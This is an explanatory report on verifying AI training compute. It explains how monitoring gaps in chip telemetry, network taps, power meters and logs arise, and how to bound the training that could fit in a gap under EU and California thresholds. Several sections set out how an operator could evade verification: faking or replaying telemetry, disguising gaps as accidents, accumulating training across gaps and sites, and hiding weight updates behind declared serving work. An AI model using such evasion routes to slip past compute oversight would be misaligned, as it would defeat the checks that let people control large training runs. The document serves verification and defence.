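# Gaps in compute monitoring and what can be learned afterwards about an unobserved training run

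## What compute monitoring records

Compute monitoring is the practice of recording what AI chips do, so that someone other than their owner can check how the owner uses them. It matters mainly for rules on large training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, by repeatedly adjusting them on data. The largest runs occupy thousands of chips for months, and a rule that limits them or requires companies to report them works only if somebody can see what the chips are doing. Sometimes monitoring fails for a few hours or days. This leaves a monitoring gap, a period for which no trustworthy record exists of what some or all of the chips did.

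Chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and take up little room, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, adds that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

### Training and serving

Training repeats a loop of three steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples, often text, through the model and compare its predictions with the right answers. In the backward pass, they work back from the error to calculate the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The optimiser step then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the loop starts again with a new batch. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*,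 estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for the size of a run) as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it.

No single chip could finish a large run in a useful time, and few could even hold the model in memory, so operators spread the work over thousands of accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation such as the NVIDIA H100. Each group of chips processes its own share of the batch, and the groups then pool their gradients over the network so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. The faster chips have to wait for the slower ones, so the whole cluster computes, exchanges and updates in step, often about once a second. This rhythm is the run's cadence. The software also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint,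 to storage, so that a crash loses some hours of work rather than the entire run.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for its users. The weights stay fixed, and the chips do only forward passes, producing an answer one word fragment at a time. Small groups of chips handle separate requests without pooling gradients, and the load rises and falls with use. Some of these differences are visible from outside the facility. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated a facility and found that training produced a regular pulse in the power draw, while serving did not. But a training run that uses reinforcement learning can spend much of its time on computation that looks like serving, because the model generates many attempts at a task before the software adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts scored.

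### Operator, verifier and declared work

The operator runs the monitored chips, and the verifier, an outside party such as a regulator, another state or an international agency, checks what the operator used them for. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plans for a worst case in which the operator is a government colluding with all its domestic companies and the verifier wants to steal the model. Because of the risk of theft, the verifier cannot be allowed to look at everything. Sending an inspector into the building does not help much either, since a person standing beside a rack of servers learns almost nothing about the computation inside.

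Most proposals therefore begin with the operator declaring what the chips did, and the verifier then checks that declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that declarations cover weights, data, code and details of how heavily the hardware was used. The operator would supply these in a protected form that lets the verifier run tests without taking away any secrets.

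One is whether the declared work is true. The verifier can have trusted chips re-run randomly chosen pieces of it and see whether the results match. (A true declaration can still describe a forbidden run, so a check against the rules has to follow.)

The other question is whether the chips ran anything else. This is harder to answer because it requires proof that something did not happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. For example, a site with 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm 7 million, the verifier and operator still have to settle what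 the other 200,000 could have achieved. One day without trustworthy records would put up to 240,000 more in doubt.

Undeclared work could also take place at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task, with separate tools. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses ways to confirm where chips are as a remedy for smuggling. A monitoring gap, by contrast, occurs at a known site, where the verifier has an address, a chip count, records from before and after the gap, and an operator to question. Any attempt to reconstruct what happened during the gap starts from those.

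### Four sources of data

Telemetry is what a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use, clock speeds and traffic to and from the host computer. Every NVIDIA GPU (the most common kind of AI chip) since the Pascal generation supplies them without slowing down or exposing weights or training data. How far the readings can be trusted depends on who is under suspicion. If it is a customer renting chips in the cloud, the cloud company can take the readings from a level below the customer's software. If it is the operator, the readings pass through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that such an operator can fake them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume some hardware protection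 against tampering, and their results for this case depend on it. Each reading describes a single moment and is lost unless a program requests and saves it, and the operator normally holds the saved file.

A network tap is a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints the data passing through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hash commitments, which are short fingerprints that commit the operator to the exact data without revealing it. In Cankaya's larger design, the verifier receives only these hashes and the operator stores the data. The verifier can later demand a random sample of the stored data, and any altered data in it would not match its hash. If the operator switched the taps off, the verifier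 would notice a gap in the series of hashes.

Taps on the wires outside a building don't capture the gradients exchanged inside it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes placing taps on internal links as well. But according to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign or modify the hardware next to the chip to capture everything that passes between chips. Encryption is also an obstacle unless the operator shares the key.

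Analogue sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions from outside the chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models one meter for a whole facility, read 20 times a second, while *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current that feeds a GPU. The verifier can supply the sensor, or both parties can vet the design, and the operator's software plays no part in the measurement. The operator still owns the building, however, so the sensor itself needs protection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board envisages power meters that detect tampering and can remotely attest both to their readings and to their own uninterrupted integrity. Attesting to uninterrupted integrity matters most for gaps, because it lets the verifier check whether the stored record is complete. The Board's brief also states that such a meter cannot attest to the content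 of the computation. Cost is another limit. Baker and colleagues estimate that a sensor for every chip could mean making and installing millions of devices, while a sensor for every rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

The operator's own usage logs are the most ordinary source. A cluster's scheduling software records which job ran on which chips, when, and for whom, and a cloud company needs much of the same information to bill its customers. These logs can include a project's name or the version of its code, which a power meter can't record. But the operator writes the logs, decides how long to keep them, and can edit or delete them. They are much better evidence if the operator handed over a copy, or a hash of one, before any dispute arose.

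Baker and colleagues group most of this into six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance alone. The first is a set of security features inside the chip that go well beyond telemetry. The chip would start only with approved system software and would sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. The second layer is network taps, and the third combines analogue sensors with re-running declared work. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These three are unaffected by a power cut that stops every instrument in a building, because the staff still know what they were working on. Many staff are usually involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, although Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce such numbers. They also note that a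 violator could confine the work to a small, well-vetted group.

### What exists in late 2026

Very little compute monitoring is in use as a check on operators. So far, governments have mostly asked for reports. The United States required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the European Union, the United States and China among those that have introduced some form of oversight with self-reporting by developers, and notes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An audit may test a company's statements more thoroughly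 than a reporting form does, but it does not provide a continuous record of what the chips did.

The verification systems are proposals and prototypes. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first, and a year later Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested". The experts behind the UN brief could not agree on whether hardware-based verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars or was impossible. Work has since picked up. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, with analogue sensors among the topics. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August on a small group of engineers developing the technology. But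 *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a 1 December survey by a self-described non-expert, still found the tools unready to deploy. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Some recent work concerns how models are served. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that a given response came from it. Such a proof verifies the declared work for that response, but not what else the chips were doing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in regimes under which monitored chips may only serve permitted models, and contrasts them with regimes that allow training up to a limit, which are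 harder to check. If the rules forbid all training, the verifier needs to know whether any took place during a gap in monitoring, but if they set a limit, the verifier also needs to know how much.

There have been few pilots. The UK AI Security Institute ran one with Anthropic and OpenMined, which Baker and colleagues mention, but it tested a way of running safety evaluations confidentially and did not monitor a data centre. Any pilot of chip monitoring now under way at a working AI data centre has had little publicity. The measurements come from settings much smaller than a large training run, which would use thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200, and Rahman and Tajdari gathered about 117 chip-hours of telemetry on machines with at most eight chips each.

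## How gaps in monitoring arise

Little compute monitoring is in use, so most evidence about how it would fail comes from ordinary cloud computing. Cloud companies keep security logs and chip telemetry for themselves and their customers, and they publish notices when those records fail.

### From sensor to analysis

A reading passes through several stages before anyone can use it. A sensor takes the measurement, a program on the same machine holds it in a local buffer and sends it over a network, a central system stores it, and an analyst searches the stored data. A failure at any stage leaves a gap in the data the analyst sees, but the chance of filling that gap later depends on where the failure occurred.

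Readings that a sensor never took cannot be recovered later. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) studied GPUs at a computing centre in Göttingen that had "fallen off the bus", meaning that the host computer could no longer reach them. They had complete records for only five incidents. In all five, some or all of the GPU readings vanished at about the moment of failure, mostly with no earlier warning in temperature or power. The collecting software may keep reporting the server's other GPUs, which makes the missing one easy to overlook. Software can also fail to record events. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not consistently log certain changes to those agents.

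Records are more likely to be recoverable when the sensor keeps measuring and only the upload fails. This happened to Microsoft from about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024. Microsoft's review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, traces the failure to a fix for a different problem. The fix could jam the part of the monitoring program that uploaded data, while the rest of the program kept collecting data and saving it to a cache on each machine. Restarting the machine cleared the jam and let the cached records upload. But the cache had a size limit, and once full it overwrote its oldest records, which nobody could recover. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024), took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, periodically restarting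 the machines. Cybersecurity Dive reported a partial loss of more than two weeks of security logs, and some services had trouble until 3 October.

A larger cache would have saved more, and it would not have to be very large to hold chip telemetry. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 63 servers that collected about 750 kinds of readings every 30 seconds, for a total of 126 GB in 55 days. That is about 36 MB per server per day, so one gigabyte of local storage would hold nearly four weeks of a server's readings. The storage also has to survive a loss of power. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes diagnostic data that Meta holds temporarily in a server's working memory, which a power cut would erase.

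Without a buffer, a failed transmission can destroy the record at once. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into several smaller ones (OpenAI, 2026). One of these lacked a setting it needed to publish audit logs, which record who changed what in a customer's account, so it dropped the events. OpenAI fixed the fault on 19 February 2026 and began rebuilding the missing months from its databases, but it could restore only part of the record. It could not recover the details of who had made each change, and for several kinds of update it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item.

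Central storage can also reject logs sent to it. Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for US government agencies, failed to ingest some logs between 4 and 17 December 2025 because of a new encryption requirement on its storage, according to a notice collected by the outage-tracking site Pingoru (2025).

Failures at the analysis stage are usually the least harmful, because the data may still exist. In April 2026, a storage problem at the GPU cloud company Nebius stopped customers from reading logs, metrics and audit trails overnight. According to Nebius' *Degraded logs, metrics and audit trails availability* (2026), writes were only delayed. Analysts can also report a gap that doesn't exist. In August 2025, Cloud.gov announced that database logs were missing, but an engineer then found that the search query was wrong and the logs were complete, according to a second notice on Pingoru (2025). Analysis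 can also suffer if the recordings used for comparison are incomplete or corrupted. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested this problem.

### Planned gaps between samples

Most instruments take readings at intervals, so a monitor leaves short gaps even when it works properly. Rahman and Tajdari read their chips once a second, Lablup every 30 seconds, and the Göttingen data have one reading about every ten minutes. A training run that repeats its steps once a second would complete about 600 steps between two Göttingen readings. Readings that far apart can show that a chip was hot and busy all day, but not how often the training steps repeated.

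How much activity a monitor misses between readings also depends on what it counts. Lablup recorded the number of programs running at each reading, which leaves the preceding 30 seconds unobserved. It also recorded a running total of interrupts, the signals that devices send to a processor when they need it to respond. The difference between two totals gives the number of interrupts between those readings. A running total can therefore show how much happened during an outage in data collection, provided the counter kept running and no restart reset it.

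The intervals between physical checks are much longer. In Cankaya's proposed verification system, cameras, sensors or guards would watch the equipment continuously, but inspectors would only occasionally examine random samples of the analogue components and any anti-tamper seals.

### Extent and visibility

A gap can affect one or all monitoring channels, and some or all chips. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, had two partial monitoring failures on 21 July 2026. IsDown's *Degraded metrics and logs in EU-NORTH* (2026) reports that customers in two of its northern European zones may have lost metrics and logs for about an hour. IsDown's *Metrics and monitoring unavailable in US-EAST* (2026) describes a 22-minute failure in which customers in the eastern United States could not see their metrics, while those elsewhere in the country could. The chips kept working during both failures.

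A verifier with a separate power meter or network tap would probably still have had some record of those chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for this reason. However, records that look independent can share a component. Microsoft's fault also reduced the logs of its Azure Trusted Signing service, so Microsoft charged customers too little. Anyone checking the logs for completeness against the bills could have found that the two agreed.

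Whether the verifier notices a gap matters as much as how large the gap is. A verifier who knows about a gap can date it, question the operator and secure other records before they expire. In a silent failure, monitoring stops without raising an alarm, and the missing data can be mistaken for a period of low activity. OpenAI's failure lasted about three months because a second, unrelated fault had disrupted the alerts and nobody had set an alarm for a drop in log volume. OpenAI learned of the failure from a customer. In the Cloud.gov case of early December, the failing program reported no errors, which delayed detection.

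Silent failures also make the stated start of a gap unreliable. According to Pingoru (2025), Cloud.gov first described another incident as lasting a few hours on 15 December 2025, but later analysis showed that it had begun on 19 November. At Göttingen on 12 June 2025, a server's GPU readings disappeared around 07:30 UTC, but the centre's health check didn't catch the failure until many hours later. A verifier who learns of a gap should therefore look for the last reading known to be good, which may be much older than the first complaint.

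An alarm may depend on the same system whose failure it is meant to report. According to Datadog's *Multiple products impacted with data delays* (2025), the monitoring company could not promptly update its public status page during an outage on 20 October 2025. Datadog had filled in the delayed metrics and logs by 22 October.

### Faults, maintenance, power cuts and deliberate acts

Most of the cases so far were faults, and many followed a routine software change. Maintenance can also cause gaps, even when its purpose is to improve monitoring. CoreWeave's *Planned Maintenance In Progress* (2026) announced the installation of permanent power meters at a Canadian site from 13 to 16 October 2026. Technicians were to isolate 24 power distribution systems one at a time while the equipment ran on its remaining supplies. A meter on an isolated supply would have read zero even though the chips were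 still computing. A verifier who relies on power meters therefore needs the maintenance schedule and a reading from every supply.

Power cuts usually stop the chips along with the instruments. On 22 October 2026, a CoreWeave site in the eastern United States lost both of its utility feeds, according to the company's notices in Pingoru's *CoreWeave Outage History* (2026). Some server racks suffered damage related to cooling. CoreWeave restored most capacity within a day, but power and cooling failed again on 25 October, and the company closed the incident only on 3 November, more than 11 days after it began. Servers came back at different times, so many chips were out of action for much less time than the incident lasted. The site also ran on backup generators for part of the time, and a meter on the utility feed alone would have missed that electricity.

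None of these companies reported a deliberate cause. Cankaya argues that switching off the network taps would leave a visible gap, so a cheating operator who wanted to stay hidden would have to make the taps produce false output that looked plausible and also passed later checks. An operator might still hope to pass off a visible gap as an accident, which would be more plausible if accidents were common.

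### How often large clusters stop

Interruptions are very common in large training runs. Meta's Llama 3 run, described in 2024, used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures from Meta. A recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day across the cluster, compared with nearly eight for Llama 3 on half as many GPUs. The rate per server had fallen by about 40%. GPU memory was the most frequent cause, with 155 of 678 interruptions. Software bugs caused 48 and host maintenance caused 42.

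Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. That is nearly three times the rate they would get by scaling up their 32,000-GPU rate in proportion to the number of servers. Lablup cites another estimate of one every 30 minutes. Smaller clusters go much longer between failures, and Lablup's 504 GPUs had 17 failure events in 55 days.

An interruption in training is easily confused with a monitoring gap when the record is partial, although telemetry can continue while a job is down. During an interruption, power draw falls, the regular pattern of training activity stops, and spare servers replace those that drop out. A reboot may also erase telemetry the machine had not yet sent. At nine interruptions a day, a 90-day run would have about 800, too many for a verifier to treat each one as suspicious.

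The length of a stop is a little more informative. Salpekar and colleagues measured recovery times of up to ten minutes at about 100,000 GPUs, after much work to shorten them. Lablup reports median downtimes of 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual ones, though from a small sample. A stop of several days would be unusual by these standards, but it can have an innocent cause, as the one after the October power cut did.

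### Making missing records evident

Monitoring designers can do much to turn silent failures into visible gaps. The simplest method is to number the records. If number 1,042 follows number 1,040, one is missing. But the numbering has to start early in the chain. Sequence numbers would have exposed OpenAI's dropped events only if the service had numbered each event before trying to publish it. Numbering also cannot reveal events that the sensor never registered, and it reveals a loss at the end of the series only when another record arrives.

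A heartbeat is a message sent at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report, so that a missing message serves as a warning. Prometheus, the monitoring system used at Göttingen, provides a similar signal by requesting readings from each machine on a schedule and recording whether the request succeeded and how many readings came back. Bidollahkhani and colleagues used a collapse in the number of readings to date the GPU failures. This count can reveal a missing chip even when the machine answers every request. A heartbeat shows that the program sending it is running, but the sensor that the program reads may have stopped.

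To create a signed timestamp, the device attaches the time to a reading and signs both with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can alter them unnoticed. The signature does not prove that the clock was right or that the reading was true. In network taps, timestamps also create a confidentiality risk, because a malicious tap could hide stolen information in their last digits. Cankaya therefore leaves timestamps out and has the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The operator's equipment may also release hashes in batches or at random times to block leaks through timing, and the verifier could then date the start of a gap only roughly.

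Chained hash commitments protect the order and content of a whole series of records. The hash for record 500 covers that record and the hash for record 499, which also covers the hash for record 498, and so on. Changing or removing an old record therefore changes every later hash. An operator who controls the chain could recalculate it from the altered record onward, so the verifier needs to receive some of the hashes as they are made. Cankaya also suggests that taps sign a running summary of all their hashes, to expose an operator who drops some of them on the way to the verifier.

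Who holds the secret key matters just as much. Microsoft protects certain Windows log files with a keyed hash, but administrators have access to the key, so the protection works against an intruder without administrator rights but would not convince a verifier who suspects the administrators. Even if the keys are secure, an unbroken chain of records proves only that nobody changed the records after they were added. A faulty sensor can produce an unbroken chain of wrong readings, and a break in the chain does not show what the chips did during the gap.

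### Fault or intent

A mismatch between records is also poor evidence of motive, because a failed match looks the same whatever caused it. Cankaya points out that a hash may fail to match because of attempted evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case.

Chips can also calculate wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during the training of Gemini. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent corruption, to seven servers. Finding the causes took from several hours to several days. If a verifier re-ran declared work that such a server had corrupted, the results would differ even though the declaration was honest.

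Missing data raises the same difficulty. Under Cankaya's rules, an operator who cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. This gives operators a strong reason to keep backups, but an honest operator whose cache overwrote itself, as Microsoft's did, would fail just like one who deleted the evidence. Cankaya warns that if operators can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, the threat of detection will no longer deter them, and that if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

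Even operators with full access to their own machines cannot explain every failure. Meta listed seven of its 678 interruptions as having an unknown cause, and Lablup could not explain four of the 21 server failures it examined. An outside verifier would probably leave a larger share unexplained. Cankaya therefore wants tests before deployment to find the usual sources of false alarms, and an agreed procedure for investigating any remaining anomalies, set in advance.

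## How much training could fit in a gap

A verifier who cannot tell why monitoring failed can still estimate the most training the chips could have done during the gap. If that amount is far too small to break the rules, the cause of the failure matters much less.

### The ceiling

The calculation multiplies four quantities:

computation = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

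*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the same formula to measure declared training runs. The peak rate is how many operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that rate that the work achieves. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60% for training language models. Chips fall short of the peak rate mainly because they wait for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

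Suppose an operator declares that a site with 100,000 H100 chips is serving models, and monitoring of the whole site then fails for 72 hours. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations a second for numbers stored in 16 bits, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation, each chip would perform about 396 trillion operations a second, and the whole site about 4.0 × 10^19. Over 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, a training run could therefore use at most about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A two-hour gap would allow about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days.

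Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With this total of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, an operator could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. That would be a substantial model, but well short of the largest. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the same formula, so an operator could do a little over a quarter of its training in the 72-hour gap.

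The 40% utilisation is an assumption, and the ceiling scales in proportion to it. At 20% utilisation the 72-hour ceiling would be 5.1 × 10^24, and at 60% it would be 1.5 × 10^25. The number format matters even more, because storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 typically doubles the peak rate. Combined with 60% utilisation, this would raise the ceiling to 3.1 × 10^25. Where the format is uncertain, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest one in use, which may overstate the total. A verifier who wants a true upper limit should do the same and also assume high utilisation.

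### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

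California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rescinded US executive order also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. These thresholds trigger duties but do not ban larger runs.

| Computation (FLOP) | Time needed at the example site | What it corresponds to |
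|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 42 minutes | EU presumption that a model is general-purpose |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 23 hours | One-third of the EU systemic-risk threshold |
| 10^25 | 70 hours | EU systemic-risk threshold |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 11 days | Training of Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | 29 days | SB 53 and the rescinded US order |

The 72-hour gap only just reaches the EU threshold. It would fall short at 38% utilisation instead of 40%, and no verifier could tell the difference without records. The calculation therefore doesn't justify treating a 72-hour gap as serious and a 68-hour gap as harmless. It is better at separating gaps that differ by a factor of ten.

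The one-third figure in the table comes from the EU rules on modifying someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company modifying a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation. If the company cannot know or estimate the original amount and the model poses systemic risk, the guidelines use one-third of 10^25 instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The example site could do that much computation in a day.

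SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the operator had already declared a model at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the 72-hour gap would be long enough to push it past 10^26. A verifier should therefore add the ceiling to the compute used for the operator's largest existing model, and also consider what a new model could reach from zero. The law also covers a developer who has started a run and intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. The first three days of such a run would count, but a verifier cannot determine the operator's intent from its computing capacity.

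### Training that needs much less

A gap too short to train a large new model may be long enough to change an existing one. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of data, can take extremely little compute. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage in the training of Tülu 405B, which taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than training the original model. One thousand chips, or 1% of the example site, could do it in about 20 minutes. The model's average score on a combined set of tests rose only modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for risk.

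Reinforcement learning has produced much larger gains. OpenAI's o1 was probably built by giving GPT-4o's underlying model additional training in reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, although o1 also spent longer on each question. In a 2025 essay, writers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind estimated that the extra training took less than 10% of the computation used for GPT-4o's initial training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from about 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took one-fifth as much computation as training the underlying model. For a model first trained with 10^25 FLOP, one-fifth would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 14 hours at the example site.

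These proportions may already be out of date. According to the same essay, reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while initial training was growing four- to fivefold a year, and reasoning training was expected to make up most of the total for leading models soon. If so, the newest models need far more reinforcement learning than could fit in a gap of a few hours. But an operator with an older model could still use the methods of 2025, which take less compute.

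In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 3% of the training computation. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so these percentages may not apply to large models, but Meta used distillation to train the small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one. Rules that count only the student's training leave out most of the computation used to produce it. A verifier who checks only whether the teacher's training could fit in a gap will overlook a student trained during that gap.

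Part of the work in distillation and reinforcement learning is running a model to produce answers or training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the artificial training text took about a quarter as much computation as the initial training. At a site declared to be serving models, this work would match the declaration, so the operator could do it in full view of the monitors and keep only the weight updates for the gap. The ceiling therefore limits how much training took place in the gap, but not how much computation contributed to the result.

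As training methods improve, the same amount of computation can also produce a more capable model. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that trend holds, training during a 72-hour gap a year from now could produce a model as capable as about nine days of training at the same site would today.

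### Adding up gaps

Training can continue across several gaps without losing progress, because the operator can save a checkpoint when monitoring returns and load it in the next gap. Ten gaps of 72 hours at the example site would provide just over 10^26 FLOP, and a two-hour gap every ten days would provide more than 10^25 FLOP in a year. Each restart uses some of the available time. Meta's recovery time at this scale is up to ten minutes, which would use about 8% of a two-hour gap and make a ten-minute gap nearly useless.

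A verifier therefore needs to keep a running total of chip-hours across gaps. Each of 36 two-hour gaps would look far too small to matter under the EU threshold if judged alone. Total chip-hours are a better measure than the number of gaps, since a gap affecting 5,000 chips for 40 hours provides as much capacity as one affecting 100,000 chips for two hours.

Gaps at different sites should be added together, because the operator can copy a checkpoint from one site to another. Seferis and Fist studied the equivalent problem for cloud companies, where a customer might split a large training job among several accounts or providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. They propose a two-stage check. First, the provider looks at each job's total computation, its rate of computation and the speed of the links between its servers, and keeps the job for the second stage if any of the three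 is high. For a legal threshold of 10^26, they suggest setting the limit on total computation at 10^24, because small jobs may be parts of a large one. Second, the provider goes through every period between the customer's first and last jobs and adds up the jobs that follow one another, along with jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data.

A two-hour gap at the example site falls below 10^24 FLOP, but the first stage would still include it because it tests the rate of computation separately, and that rate is very high. Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit low enough that training a leading model under it would take at least three or four years. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, the limit would be about 2,700 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

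The paper does not test the method on real jobs. The method also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs and that those providers will share records, which would require governments to cooperate. It helps that disguising a job can add activity but cannot reduce the computation that training requires. The ceiling also stays the same however the operator disguises the work.

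Adding gaps that overlap in time is harder to justify, because two sites can work on one model simultaneously only if they exchange updates. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 cut that exchange by a factor of about 500, but they used only four servers and models with at most about a billion weights. Gaps that occur one after another require no such exchange, so the verifier can simply add them.

The period over which to add up gaps is a matter of judgement. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that takes longer would be out of date on release, and 18 months seems a reasonable period for a running total of gaps too. But a longer period includes more gaps caused by ordinary faults, and at a large operator those alone may eventually exceed any threshold.

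Averaging the records can also hide gaps. Erben and colleagues consider a separate log for every GPU unwieldy at 100,000 chips and suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run. Even a monthly average would conceal a two-hour gap, which is less than 0.3% of the month. It would be better for the operator to report averages but keep the detailed logs for a verifier who needs to determine when a gap occurred.

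Companies also share sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run on clouds belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it is debatable whose computation this is. The developer may be unable to switch those chips to other work. A verifier adding up one developer's gaps would need to know which of the cloud company's chips that developer could have used. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue more generally in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes in rules based on computation.

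### Subtracting verified work

The ceiling assumes that every chip was training for the whole gap. The operator of the example site will reply that most of the chips were serving customers, and may be able to prove it for much of the time by letting the verifier re-run some of the logged requests. Under compute accounting, the verifier then subtracts the confirmed work and counts all the rest as training.

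The 72-hour gap contains 7.2 million chip-hours, each of which provides about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the verifier confirms 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 could have supplied at most 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That is one-tenth of the EU threshold and less than a third of the amount at which someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations, but it is still enough for substantial fine-tuning.

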